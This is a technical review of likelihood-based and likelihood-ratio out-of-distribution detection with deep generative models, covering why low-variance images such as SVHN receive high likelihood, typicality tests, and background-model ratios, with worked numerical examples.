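# Likelihood-ratio methods for out-of-distribution detection and their sensitivity to input variance

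## Density models, likelihood thresholds and changes of contrast

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of deciding whether an input comes from the same distribution as a model's training data (in-distribution, or ID) or from a different one (OOD). The task matters because a classifier assigns one of its known labels to every input, even an OOD one. In *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019) give the example of software that identifies bacteria from DNA. If a sequence comes from a species missing from the training data, the software may still label it as a known species with high confidence.

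One simple detector fits a probability density to the training inputs and flags any input with a low density. It is known to miss out-of-distribution images whose pixel values vary little. Researchers developed likelihood-ratio detectors, which compare the fitted density with a second one, largely to fix this problem. Whether the fix still works when only an image's contrast changes is a separate question, and stating it precisely requires some definitions.

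### The detection task

The usual test case pairs two datasets of small colour images. CIFAR-10 contains photographs of animals and vehicles, and SVHN contains house numbers cropped from street photographs. Researchers train a model on CIFAR-10 alone, then test it on a mix of new CIFAR-10 images and SVHN images. The detector should flag the SVHN images as out-of-distribution and accept the CIFAR-10 images.

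The detector computes a score for each image and compares it with a cutoff. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) describes the benchmark as binary classification, where flagging an ID input is a false positive and missing an OOD input is a false negative. If high scores mean OOD, raising the cutoff reduces false positives but increases false negatives.

Whether a change of contrast makes an input OOD depends on the definition of "OOD". Ren and colleagues count an input as OOD when its class is not among the training classes, so a darkened photograph of a dog is still ID for a CIFAR-10 model. Under the wider definition, based on the training distribution, the same photograph is OOD if the training data contain almost no images that dark. Rescaling the contrast of the house numbers tests whether the detector still flags them, while rescaling the dogs is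 a separate experiment that tests how often it flags pictures most users would want it to accept.

Anomaly detection and novelty detection are closely related to out-of-distribution detection. Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, note that people use the names interchangeably, though anomaly detection, strictly defined, allows some abnormal samples in the training data.

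### How a model assigns a likelihood

A density model is a function $p(x)$ that is never negative and integrates to one over all possible inputs. For a 32×32 colour image, $x$ is a list of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. The model trained on the ID data is the *target model* $p$. Training adjusts its parameters to maximise the average of $\log p(x)$ over the training images, which amounts to fitting $p$ to the distribution those images came from.

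Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) point out in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* that a density must be integrated over a region to give a probability, and that its value at a single point can be far above one. In this literature, "likelihood" usually means the density at a single point, even when the input is unlike the model's training data.

Three families of neural network dominate the experiments.

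An **autoregressive model**, such as PixelCNN, puts the pixel values in a fixed order and predicts each one from those before it. The log-likelihood is then a sum:

$$\log p(x) = \sum_{d=1}^{D} \log p(x_d \mid x_1, \dots, x_{d-1}).$$

Each term is the log-probability that the network gave to the value which actually occurred, so the total is exact.

A **normalizing flow**, such as Glow, is an invertible function $f$ that turns an image into a list $z$ of the same length. The model gives $z$ a simple density $p_Z$, typically a standard Gaussian, and the change-of-variables formula carries that density back to the image:

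$$\log p(x) = \log p_Z(f(x)) + \log \left| \det \frac{\partial f}{\partial x} \right|.$$

The determinant measures how strongly $f$ stretches volume near $x$. In one dimension, if $f(x) = 2x$, the density at $x$ is twice the Gaussian density at $2x$. Flows also give exact density values, which is why Nalisnick and colleagues chose them for their closer analysis.

A **variational autoencoder (VAE)** assumes that a short hidden code $z$ generates each image. The exact likelihood would need an integral over every possible code. A second network, the encoder $q(z \mid x)$, proposes plausible codes for a given image, and this yields a lower bound:

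$$\log p(x) \ge \mathbb{E}_{q}[\log p(x \mid z)] - \mathrm{KL}(q(z \mid x) \,\|\, p(z)).$$

The first term rewards codes that reproduce the image well. The second, a Kullback–Leibler divergence, penalizes codes that are far from the prior distribution $p(z)$. A detector that thresholds this bound is using an approximation to the likelihood, and the approximation error can vary from image to image.

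Pixel values in an 8-bit image are whole numbers from 0 to 255, so a continuous density model could reach arbitrarily high likelihoods by placing ever narrower spikes on those numbers. Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015), in *A note on the evaluation of generative models*, describe a remedy called dequantization, which adds uniform random noise between 0 and 1 to every pixel value. They show that the average log-density of the noisy data then never exceeds the average log-probability that the corresponding discrete model gives to the original data. *Information Theoretic Learning for Diffusion Models with Warm Start* (2025) still calls dequantization standard.

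### Bits per dimension and the threshold rule

Log-likelihoods of whole images are large numbers, so papers often divide them by the number of values $D$ and report bits per dimension:

$$\text{bits per dimension} = -\frac{\log_2 p(x)}{D}.$$

Fewer bits per dimension mean a higher likelihood. *Pixel Recurrent Neural Networks* (2016) explains the unit as the number of bits that a compression scheme based on the model would need for each colour value. The Glow model of Nalisnick and colleagues averaged 3.464 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10 test images. Each image has 3,072 values, so the average is about 10,640 bits per image, compared with 24,576 bits uncompressed.

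Small differences in bits per dimension correspond to very large density ratios. A gap of 0.01 bits per dimension is about 31 bits for the whole image, which makes one density roughly 1.8 billion times the other. The figure also depends on how pixel values are scaled. Dividing every value by 256 before modelling lowers it by exactly 8 bits per dimension. This shift is the same for all images, so it does not change their ranking. Changing the contrast of one image instead moves that image to a different point in the same coordinates.

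The plain detector goes back to *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation* (Bishop, 1994). Bishop wanted to know when to distrust a neural network that monitored oil flow in pipelines. *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2020) gives the rule as flagging $x$ whenever $p(x) \le \lambda$. One chooses the level $\lambda$ so that the accepted region holds a set share of the ID distribution, say 95%.

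Thresholding $\log p(x)$ is equivalent to thresholding $p(x)$, since the logarithm preserves order. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (2020) adds that one can always set the cutoff from observed scores. For instance, one can sort 10,000 held-out CIFAR-10 images by $\log p(x)$ and put the cutoff at the 500th lowest value, so that about 5% of future ID images fall below it. The procedure fixes only that error rate, because the number of OOD images the detector misses depends on their likelihoods, which were not used to set the cutoff.

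The rule therefore works only if foreign inputs get lower likelihood than familiar ones. Nalisnick and colleagues found that models trained on CIFAR-10 give higher likelihood to images of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images. Zhang and Wischik (2022), in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, observe that thresholding $p(x)$ is the same as thresholding its ratio to a constant density, so the rule already compares two densities.

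### Measuring detection with AUROC

Most papers report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), because results would be hard to compare if each paper chose its own cutoff. The curve plots the share of OOD inputs flagged against the share of ID inputs flagged, over all cutoffs. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) interpret the area more intuitively as the probability that a random OOD input gets a more anomalous score than a random ID input. Ties count as half.

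Suppose the score is bits per dimension, so that a high value should mean OOD. Five ID images score 3.2, 3.4, 3.5, 3.7 and 3.9, and two OOD images score 2.4 and 3.3. The OOD image has the higher score in only one of the ten pairs of an ID and an OOD image (3.3 against 3.2), so the AUROC is 0.1.

An uninformative score would land near 0.5, because it would order about half the pairs correctly by chance. A value of 0.1 means that the score separates the two groups rather well but puts them in the wrong order, so reversing its sign would give 0.9. Without that reversal, the score is a worse detector than chance, and a cutoff at 3.6 flags two ID images and neither of the OOD ones. Reversing the sign is not a safe fix, because it requires knowing in advance whether OOD inputs will score higher or lower than ID inputs, and the answer may differ between OOD datasets.

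An AUROC of 0.5 can occur even when two cutoffs would separate the groups perfectly. If the two OOD images scored 2.4 and 4.5, for example, one would score below all five in-distribution images and the other above all five. A *typicality test* can detect both because it flags inputs whose likelihood is unusually high or low for the model.

AUROC also does not depend on how rare OOD inputs are in use, so Hendrycks and Gimpel report the area under the precision–recall curve too, which depends on the proportions of in-distribution and OOD inputs.

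### The image datasets

The same few collections recur throughout the experiments:

- **CIFAR-10**: 32×32 colour photographs of animals and vehicles in ten classes.
- **CIFAR-100**: photographs in the same format, in 100 classes.
- **SVHN**: 32×32 colour crops of house numbers.
- **MNIST**: 28×28 greyscale handwritten digits.
- **FashionMNIST**: 28×28 greyscale pictures of clothes, shoes and bags.
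- **notMNIST**: greyscale letters from A to J in many typefaces.
- **CelebA**: photographs of celebrities' faces, which experimenters usually shrink.
- **ImageNet32 and TinyImageNet**: reduced versions of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.
- **80 Million Tiny Images**: a very large, mixed collection of 32×32 images from the web.
- **Constant and Uniform**: artificial images, the former with one value at every pixel, the latter with an independent random value at each.

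Preprocessing can change an image's statistics before any contrast adjustment. *Towards Out-of-Distribution Detection with Divergence Guarantee in Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2020) converts every dataset to 32×32×3. For the 28×28 greyscale sets, it copies the single channel three times and pads the border with zeros. The padding makes 240 of the 1,024 pixels in each image black, which lowers the image's mean by almost a quarter.

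### Contrast and brightness on four pixels

Let $m$ be the mean of an image's pixel values. A *contrast change* with factor $a$ multiplies every deviation from that mean:

$$x' = m + a(x - m).$$

A contrast change with factor $a$ leaves the mean $m$ unchanged and multiplies the variance by $a^2$. A *brightness change* with factor $b$ multiplies each value by $b$, $x' = bx$, so it multiplies the mean by $b$ and the variance by $b^2$. A brightness change is thus a contrast change with $a = b$ followed by a shift of the mean.

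The table shows the effect of applying several factors to a greyscale image with the four pixel values 60, 100, 140 and 180. The resulting values are clipped to the range 0–255 and rounded to whole numbers, as they would be in an 8-bit file.

| Change | Pixel values after it | Mean | Variance | Variance by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60, 100, 140, 180 | 120 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Contrast, a = 0.5 | 90, 110, 130, 150 | 120 | 500 | 500 |
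| Brightness, b = 0.5 | 30, 50, 70, 90 | 60 | 500 | 500 |
| Contrast, a = 3 | 0, 60, 180, 255 | 123.75 | 9,942 | 18,000 |
| Brightness, b = 1.5 | 90, 150, 210, 255 | 176.25 | 3,867 | 4,500 |
| Contrast, a = 0.01 | 119, 120, 120, 121 | 120 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Contrast, a = 0.005 | 120, 120, 120, 120 | 120 | 0 | 0.05 |

Halving an image's contrast and halving its brightness give the same variance but very different means, so an experiment that varies only brightness cannot show whether the variance or the mean changed the score. At $a = 3$ the formula gives pixel values of −60 and 300. Clipping these to 0 and 255 removes almost half of the expected variance and shifts the mean, which a change of contrast should leave fixed.

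Rounding loses detail when $a$ is small. At $a = 0.01$ the two middle pixels merge, and at $a = 0.005$ the picture disappears. Zhang and colleagues use contrast factors from 0.005, for notMNIST, up to 10, for MNIST. At 0.005 the full range from black to white shrinks to 1.3 levels, so a notMNIST letter saved as an 8-bit file would keep at most three shades of grey. If the experimenter dequantizes after the contrast change, the uniform noise adds a variance of 1/12 that does not depend on $a$, so the total variance cannot fall below that value.

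Variance can also be computed over all pixel values in a dataset, where it equals the average variance within images plus the variance of the image means. A contrast change about each image's own mean multiplies only the within-image part by $a^2$, so each image keeps its average brightness. A brightness change multiplies both parts by $b^2$. For colour images, $m$ can be a single mean for the whole image or a separate mean for each channel. With a single mean, lowering the contrast also reduces the colour saturation.

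### Deliberate and natural changes

All of these are deliberate changes made by applying a known formula to a finished file. They leave the objects in the picture the same, which makes them useful as a test. They can also serve as an attack. Zhang and colleagues choose the factor so that the likelihoods of OOD images align with those of ID images, and they don't need access to the model's parameters to do this.

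Natural changes in brightness and contrast happen before the image file is created. Le Lan and Dinh describe an image as the result of an object, the lighting, the camera's position, the lens and the sensor. Dim light comes closest to a brightness change. If a camera stores values in proportion to the light raised to the power 1/2.2, a common approximation, halving the light multiplies the stored values by about 0.73. Haze comes closer to a contrast change because it adds stray light and flattens differences.

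Multiplying an image's pixel values by $b$ only approximates the effect of dusk or shadow. In dim light a sensor collects fewer photons, so random noise is larger relative to the signal, whereas multiplying a finished file by $b$ scales signal and noise equally. Cameras also lengthen the exposure or amplify the signal to compensate for dim light, and a shadow may cover only half the scene. A detector's response to $x' = bx$ is therefore stronger evidence of how it depends on scale than of how it would behave at dusk.

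## Why low-variance inputs can receive high likelihood

Out-of-distribution images that vary less than the training data often receive higher likelihoods than in-distribution images. Nalisnick and colleagues reported an example in 2018 with images of house numbers, which they explained mainly by variance. If they are right, changing an image's contrast also changes its likelihood. Later authors dispute how much of the effect variance explains.

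### Likelihoods of foreign images

In their main experiments, Nalisnick and colleagues used a version of Glow small enough for one graphics processor. They trained one copy on FashionMNIST and another on CIFAR-10, then measured bits per dimension, where lower values mean higher likelihood, on several kinds of input.

| Glow trained on | Its own test images | Foreign test images | A constant image | Random pixels |
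|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | 2.958 | 1.833 (MNIST) | 0.339 (black) | 8.686 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3.464 | 2.389 (SVHN) | 0.589 (mid-grey) | 15.773 |

The log-likelihood gap between CIFAR-10 and SVHN is 1.075 bits per dimension, or about 3,300 bits per image. The whole histogram of SVHN likelihoods lies to the right of the CIFAR-10 histogram, so the gap is not caused by a few unusual images.

Glow showed the same reversal on other dataset pairs. When trained on CelebA, it gave higher likelihood to SVHN than to CelebA. When trained on ImageNet, it gave much higher likelihood to SVHN than to ImageNet, and slightly higher likelihood to CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. PixelCNN and a VAE also showed the reversal on the two pairs in the table. Averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained Glow models left the gap almost unchanged. The gap was present throughout training, so stopping early would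 not have helped.

The reversal disappears when the training and test datasets are swapped. Glow trained on SVHN gives CIFAR-10 the lower likelihood, and Glow trained on MNIST does the same for FashionMNIST. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson measured this asymmetry with RealNVP, a flow closely related to Glow, in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* (2020). A likelihood threshold had an AUROC of 0.06 when they trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on SVHN, and 0.984 the other way round.

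Nalisnick and colleagues also moved pixel values towards 128, the middle of the range, and the likelihood of both CIFAR-10 and SVHN images rose. The alteration is close to a contrast change with $a$ below 1, but it also moves each image's mean towards 128, so the experiment does not separate the effect of contrast from that of average brightness.

### The one-dimensional case

A reversal of this kind can occur with a single number and a perfect model. Zhang and Wischik suppose that the ID data follow a standard normal distribution, $N(0,1)$, and that the model has learned it exactly. The OOD data come from $N(0,\varepsilon^2)$ with a small $\varepsilon$. The model's log-density is

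$$\log p(x) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\log 2\pi - \tfrac{1}{2}x^2.$$

The average of $x^2$ is 1 for the ID data and $\varepsilon^2$ for the OOD data, so

$$\mathbb{E}[\log p(x)] = -\tfrac{1}{2}\log 2\pi - \begin{cases} 1/2 & \text{for ID data,} \\ \varepsilon^2/2 & \text{for OOD data.}\end{cases}$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the average log-likelihood is −1.419 nats for ID data and −0.924 nats for OOD data. A random OOD value is closer to zero than a random ID value, and so has higher likelihood, with probability $\frac{2}{\pi}\arctan(1/\varepsilon)$, which is about 0.94 here. The AUROC of a likelihood threshold is therefore about 0.06, even though the model matches the ID distribution exactly.

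The example also reproduces the asymmetry. If the model has learned $N(0, 0.01)$ instead, the average log-likelihood is 0.88 nats for its own data and −48.6 nats for data from $N(0,1)$. Compared with the model's own data, narrow data can average at most half a nat higher under a broad model, while broad data can average arbitrarily lower under a narrow one.

### The second-order expansion

Nalisnick and colleagues extended this reasoning to images by approximating the log-density near one point $x_0$ with a quadratic function. Let $p^*$ be the distribution of the training data and $q$ the foreign distribution. The difference in expected log-likelihood is then

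$$\mathbb{E}_q[\log p(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{p^*}[\log p(x)] \approx \nabla \log p(x_0)^{\top}\big(\mathbb{E}_q[x] - \mathbb{E}_{p^*}[x]\big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\operatorname{Tr}\big\{\nabla^2 \log p(x_0)\,(\Sigma_q - \Sigma_{p^*})\big\}.$$

A positive value means the foreign images get the higher likelihood. The first term multiplies the slope of the log-density at $x_0$ by the difference between the two mean images. In the second term, the matrix of second derivatives $\nabla^2 \log p(x_0)$ describes the curvature of the log-density at $x_0$. Each $\Sigma$ is the average of $(x-x_0)(x-x_0)^\top$ over one dataset, and the trace $\operatorname{Tr}$ sums the diagonal entries of a matrix. If both datasets have mean $x_0$, the first term vanishes and each $\Sigma$ is an ordinary covariance matrix.

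The sign is easiest to find for a constant-volume flow. Nalisnick and colleagues built one by removing the scaling step from Glow's layers, so that the determinant in the change-of-variables formula is the same for every image. Only the Gaussian density of the hidden code $z$ can then differ between images. For this model they reduce the expression to

$$-\frac{1}{2\sigma_\psi^2}\sum_{c=1}^{3}\alpha_c^2 \sum_{h,w}\big(\sigma^2_{q,h,w,c} - \sigma^2_{p^*,h,w,c}\big),$$

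where $\sigma_\psi^2$ is the variance of the Gaussian, $c$ is the colour channel, and $h$ and $w$ give the pixel's position. The number $\alpha_c$ depends on the network's weights, and each $\sigma^2$ is the variance across images of the value at one position.

With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, the variances in the three channels sum to 49.6, 52.7 and 53.6 for SVHN, and to 61.9, 59.2 and 68.1 for CIFAR-10. Subtracting the CIFAR-10 sums from the SVHN sums gives three negative differences. The squares $\alpha_c^2$ cannot be negative, so the minus sign in front makes the total positive. The formula therefore predicts a higher likelihood for SVHN whatever weights the model has learned, and the trained constant-volume Glow did give SVHN the higher likelihood. Swapping the datasets reverses the sign of all three differences and therefore of the total.

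Lowering each image's contrast generally shrinks these variances too.

The derivation rests on several assumptions:

- A quadratic around one point describes the density well enough. Nalisnick and colleagues themselves call the approximation crude, and most photographs lie far from the mean image.
- The two mean images are equal. For CIFAR-10 and SVHN they differ by less than 38 brightness levels at every position, but the standard deviation of CIFAR-10's pixel values is only about 63 levels.
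- Different pixels are uncorrelated, which is plainly false for photographs.
- The shift that each layer adds does not affect the derivatives. In fact a neural network computes that shift from other pixels, and including it would add a term that could have either sign.

Low variance also explains only part of the likelihood gap. It predicts the right sign, but something else must add to the size. Under a Gaussian density fitted to its data, the most likely point has a log-likelihood only half a nat (0.72 bits) per dimension above the average. Under the ordinary Glow, SVHN scores 1.075 bits per dimension higher than CIFAR-10, and the mid-grey image scores 2.875 bits higher.

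### The typicality test and its blind spot

In high dimensions, the point where a distribution has its highest density can be very different from its samples. A standard Gaussian in $d$ dimensions has its highest density at the centre, but almost all samples lie at a distance of about $\sqrt{d}$ from it, or about 55 for $d = 3{,}072$. The samples fill a thin shell because the shell has far more volume than the region near the centre. The *typical set* is the region where $-\log p(x)$ is close to its average under the distribution, which for this Gaussian is the shell.

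Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, turned this observation into a detector. For a batch of $M$ inputs, the score is

$$\hat{\epsilon} = \left|\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} -\log p(x_m) - \hat{H}\right|,$$

where $\hat{H}$ is the average of $-\log p(x)$ over the training images. To set the cutoff, they drew 50 random batches of size $M$ from held-out ID images, computed the score of each, and took the 99th percentile.

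With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42% of two-image SVHN batches and all ten-image SVHN batches, but only about 1% of CIFAR-10 batches. The need for batches is a limitation because a deployed detector usually has to classify one image at a time, and neighbouring images may come from different sources.

Larger batches do not help when the likelihoods of in-distribution and out-of-distribution images coincide. For a PixelCNN trained on FashionMNIST, the test flagged only 1% of notMNIST batches, even with 25 images in each. For Glow trained on CelebA, the average likelihood of CIFAR-10 images was closer to the training average than that of held-out CelebA images.

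The threshold and the typicality test both use only $\log p(x)$. An image that scores near the middle of the ID range is above the threshold's cutoff and close to $\hat{H}$, so neither test flags it. Suppose an SVHN image scores 2.4 bits per dimension under the CIFAR-10 model. If increasing its contrast brings the score to about 3.46, neither test can distinguish it from an average CIFAR-10 photograph. Later experiments adjusted the contrast of whole test sets for this purpose.

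Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, give an example in which the data distribution changes but the distribution of $\log p(x)$ stays exactly the same. They take points from a standard Gaussian in the plane and flip the sign of the second coordinate whenever the two coordinates have opposite signs. All points now lie in two of the four quadrants, but each is as far from the centre as before and so has the same density under $p$. They also prove that, under a mild technical condition, any score computed from the true density $p$ is no better than chance against some OOD distributions. They add that this applies to likelihood ratios too, which are optimal only against the alternative they were built for.

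A detector can avoid this blind spot by using more than the likelihood. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2020) also starts from the mismatch between the typical set and the region of high density. As Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath describe it, the paper's test transforms training images into sequences that resemble white noise and flags any input whose sequence does not. An input therefore cannot pass just by matching the average likelihood.

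### Local pixel correlations

Kirichenko and colleagues looked inside the flows to find out what earns a high likelihood. A coupling layer in RealNVP or Glow leaves one part of the image, $x_{\text{id}}$, unchanged and transforms the rest:

$$y_{\text{change}} = \big(x_{\text{change}} + t(x_{\text{id}})\big) \odot \exp\big(s(x_{\text{id}})\big).$$

Neural networks compute the shift $t$ and the log-scale $s$, and $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The values of $s$ are added to the log-likelihood, so training favours large values. But unless $x_{\text{change}} + t(x_{\text{id}})$ is close to zero, a large scale also pushes the code $z$ away from the centre of the Gaussian, which lowers the likelihood. The model therefore does best when $-t$ accurately predicts the hidden pixels from the visible ones.

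In the usual checkerboard arrangement, each hidden pixel has visible neighbours, and neighbouring pixels tend to have similar colours in almost any picture. A RealNVP trained only on images of clothes could predict the hidden pixels of handwritten digits well. The scales it applied were especially large in plain backgrounds and patches of one colour.

Kirichenko and colleagues found a second mechanism when each layer had to predict one half of the image from the other. The first layer predicted poorly, but the later layers reconstructed even digits almost perfectly, because the first layer had encoded information about the top half in the bottom half and the next layer decoded it.

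Their strongest evidence comes from experiments that changed the network and kept the data fixed. They forced the networks that compute $s$ and $t$ to pass their information through a narrow layer of 10 or 50 numbers, which makes copying from neighbouring pixels much harder. RealNVP trained on FashionMNIST then gave FashionMNIST much higher likelihood than MNIST, reversing the usual ranking. The change helped less with CelebA, where SVHN still received slightly higher likelihood. The pixel variances were the same in every run, so variance alone cannot explain the ranking in general. This does not contradict the formula for constant-volume flows, which does not cover RealNVP because its layers rescale their inputs.

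Local correlations also explain the high bits per dimension of random pixels in the table. Values between 0 and 1 cannot have a variance above 0.25, about four times that of CIFAR-10. If the model treated pixels as independent Gaussians, quadrupling the variance with the same mean would add about 2.2 bits per dimension. Random pixels actually take 12.3 more bits per dimension than CIFAR-10 images, presumably because they cannot be predicted from their neighbours. At the other extreme, an all-black picture is far from the average picture of clothes, which has a grey shape in the middle, but it is perfectly predictable.

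Glow trained on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, encodes SVHN test images at 2.057 bits per dimension. Glow trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of animals and vehicles, encodes the same images at 2.389. Most of what the CIFAR-10 model uses to encode house numbers is therefore not specific to animals and vehicles.

The explanations based on variance and on local structure mostly agree for changes in contrast. Multiplying all deviations from an image's mean by 0.5 also halves the differences between neighbouring pixels, so predictions of a pixel from its neighbours have smaller errors. The explanations differ for shuffling the pixels of a smooth image, which keeps its variance but destroys its local structure.

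### Estimation error

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath attribute the high likelihood of some out-of-distribution images to errors in the model. They argue that sampling from the true CIFAR-10 distribution would never produce a house number. If so, SVHN images, which show house numbers, have zero density under that distribution, and a model that gives them high density has learned the wrong distribution.

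A model with only a small error can rank foreign images above genuine ones. In one worked example, the true distribution is uniform over a million images, each with probability $10^{-6}$. A model moves 1% of the total probability to 10,000 foreign images. Each foreign image then has probability $10^{-6}$, and each genuine one has $0.99 \times 10^{-6}$. The model therefore ranks every foreign image above every genuine one, although its log-likelihood on genuine data has fallen by only 0.01 nats and 99% of its samples are still genuine. The small share of foreign samples also explains why a model trained on CIFAR-10 never seems to generate house numbers.

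The example works only if the foreign images are comparatively few. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath think this is plausible for SVHN and MNIST because far fewer pixel combinations produce a smooth image than a textured one. Smoothness matters in their account too, but only because it concentrates a model's mistakes.

One objection to the typical set as an explanation is that it allows SVHN images to have positive density under the true CIFAR-10 distribution. In that case no detector could separate the two datasets perfectly, and a worse model might detect better than the true distribution. An experiment demonstrated the second possibility by treating a pretrained Glow as the true distribution and training another Glow on 40,000 of its samples. The new model fitted worse, at 3.67 bits per dimension against 3.45, but detected CelebA faces better, with an AUROC of 0.98 against 0.96.

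Evidence suggests that better solutions exist but ordinary training does not find them. Kirichenko and colleagues trained RealNVP to raise the likelihood of CIFAR-10 while lowering that of SVHN, and the model separated the two clearly. The separation did not extend to other data, as CelebA images still got likelihoods similar to those of CIFAR-10. Zhang and colleagues obtained a similar separation with the autoregressive model PixelCNN++.

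Variance alone does not explain why a model trained on images of clothes assigns any appreciable density to digits, but estimation error does. However, this explanation assumes that the two distributions share no images, and its proponents admit that nobody can test that assumption. It is also much less convincing for rescaled images. A greyed photograph of a dog could easily belong to the CIFAR-10 distribution, since some photographs are taken in fog, so its density may also be high under the true distribution.

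### The choice of prior

The Gaussian density of the hidden code, often called the prior, is another possible cause. Nalisnick and colleagues argue from their formula that replacing it would not help as long as the new density is log-concave, meaning that its logarithm never curves upwards. The argument holds for the logistic distribution. For the Laplace distribution, which they also mention, the logarithm is a straight line on each side of the peak, so the formula predicts no difference rather than a higher likelihood for SVHN. Heavy-tailed densities such as Student's $t$ are not log-concave, so the argument does not cover them. All the flows in the 2018 experiments used a standard Gaussian, so the claim about other priors was derived but not tested.

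In the ordinary Glow, SVHN images had slightly lower values of $\log p_Z(z)$ than CIFAR-10 images, but the determinant term more than made up the difference, so their total likelihood was higher. A detector that uses only the code's distance from the centre should therefore struggle to flag SVHN. In 2019, Nalisnick and colleagues found that, with Glow trained on CIFAR-10, such a detector flagged only 35% of SVHN batches of 25 images, while the typicality test flagged all of them.

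### Evidence from newer models

The reversal still appears in the results of *Out-of-distribution Detection via Frequency-regularized Generative Models* (2022). For a VAE trained on FashionMNIST, plain likelihood had an AUROC of 0.165 against MNIST but 0.998 against SVHN. The out-of-distribution dataset's mean also affects the likelihood. FashionMNIST images have black backgrounds and SVHN's house-number images usually do not, so the first term of the expansion, which is zero only when the means are equal, is probably large for SVHN.

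*Approximations to the Fisher Information Metric of Deep Generative Models* (2024) continued work on detection with such models. The experiments described above, however, all used model families from 2018 or earlier, so they do not show whether models from 2024 to 2026 rank the same datasets the same way. A closer fit to the training data would not be enough to rule out the effect, because the model in Zhang and Wischik's example shows it despite fitting its data perfectly.

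## The ratio to a background model trained on perturbed data

Smooth, predictable regions raise the likelihood of out-of-distribution images. If a second model assigns those regions the same likelihood, subtracting its log-likelihood should remove their effect. Ren and colleagues built a detector on this idea in 2019. The second model $r$, which they call a background model, has the same architecture as the target model $p$ but is trained on randomly perturbed copies of the training data. The perturbations should destroy features characteristic of the data, such as the shape of a shirt or a recurring stretch of DNA, and leave the general statistics largely intact.

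### Training and scoring the two models

The procedure has five steps:

1. Train the target model $p$ on the ID data.
2. Copy the training data and go through each copy element by element. With probability $\mu$, replace the element with a random one, which is a base (A, C, G or T) in DNA and a level from 0 to 255 in an image.
3. Train a second network $r$ of the same architecture on the damaged copies. Optionally add weight decay, a penalty on large network weights with strength $\lambda$, which makes it harder for the network to memorise details.
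4. For a new input $x$, compute $\log p(x) - \log r(x)$.
5. Flag $x$ as OOD if this score is below a cutoff.

Scoring takes about twice as long as with a single model. In the paper's main text, the replacement value always differs from the old one, but the pseudocode draws from all possible values, including the old one. With four bases and $\mu = 0.2$, the pseudocode therefore changes only 15% of the positions. With 256 pixel levels, the difference is negligible.

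For an autoregressive model, the score is a sum with one term per element:

$$\log p(x) - \log r(x) = \sum_{d=1}^{D} \log \frac{p(x_d \mid x_1, \dots, x_{d-1})}{r(x_d \mid x_1, \dots, x_{d-1})}.$$

For example, suppose the training DNA contains 35% A, 35% T, 15% G and 15% C. Each base is independent of the ones before it, except that C usually follows the pair GA. After GA, the target model gives C a probability of 0.70 and each of the other bases 0.10.

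Perturbing the data with $\mu = 0.2$, with replacements drawn uniformly from all four bases, lowers the shares of A and T to 0.8 × 0.35 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.33 each and raises those of G and C to 0.17 each. The pattern after GA also weakens, partly because some GA pairs in the perturbed data arose by chance. Suppose the background model gives C a probability of 0.40 after GA and each other base 0.20. The table shows the scores for one familiar and one foreign sequence, using natural logarithms.

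| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Log of the product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Familiar sequence** | C | G | A | C | G | C | |
| Target model | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.15 | −8.995 |
| Background model | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.17 | 0.17 | −9.113 |
| Log of the ratio | −0.125 | −0.125 | 0.059 | 0.560 | −0.125 | −0.125 | 0.118 |
| **Foreign sequence** | T | G | A | T | A | T | |
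| Target model | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.35 | −8.399 |
| Background model | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.33 | −7.816 |
| Log of the ratio | 0.059 | −0.125 | 0.059 | −0.693 | 0.059 | 0.059 | −0.583 |

Plain likelihood ranks the foreign sequence above the familiar one (−8.399 against −8.995) because the foreign sequence contains more of the common bases A and T. The ratio correctly ranks the familiar sequence higher. Most of the difference between their ratios comes from the fourth position, where the familiar sequence follows the learned pattern and the foreign one does not.

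### The assumptions behind the subtraction

Ren and colleagues justify the method with three assumptions:

1. Every element of an input belongs either to a background part $x_B$ or to a semantic part $x_S$, and the two parts are independent, so that $p(x) = p(x_B)\,p(x_S)$.
2. Both models fit the background equally well, so that $p(x_B) \approx r(x_B)$.
3. The target model is more sharply peaked than the background model on the semantic part.

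If they hold, the background terms cancel and the score is approximately $\log p(x_S) - \log r(x_S)$.

Background and object are not independent in images. In FashionMNIST, the black pixels around a boot trace its outline, so the background alone almost identifies the object. But the argument doesn't need independence if the model is autoregressive, because the log-likelihood is then a sum over positions, which can be split into background and semantic positions without any assumption. The argument does need the two models' predictions to agree at each background position, given everything that came before it, including parts of the object.

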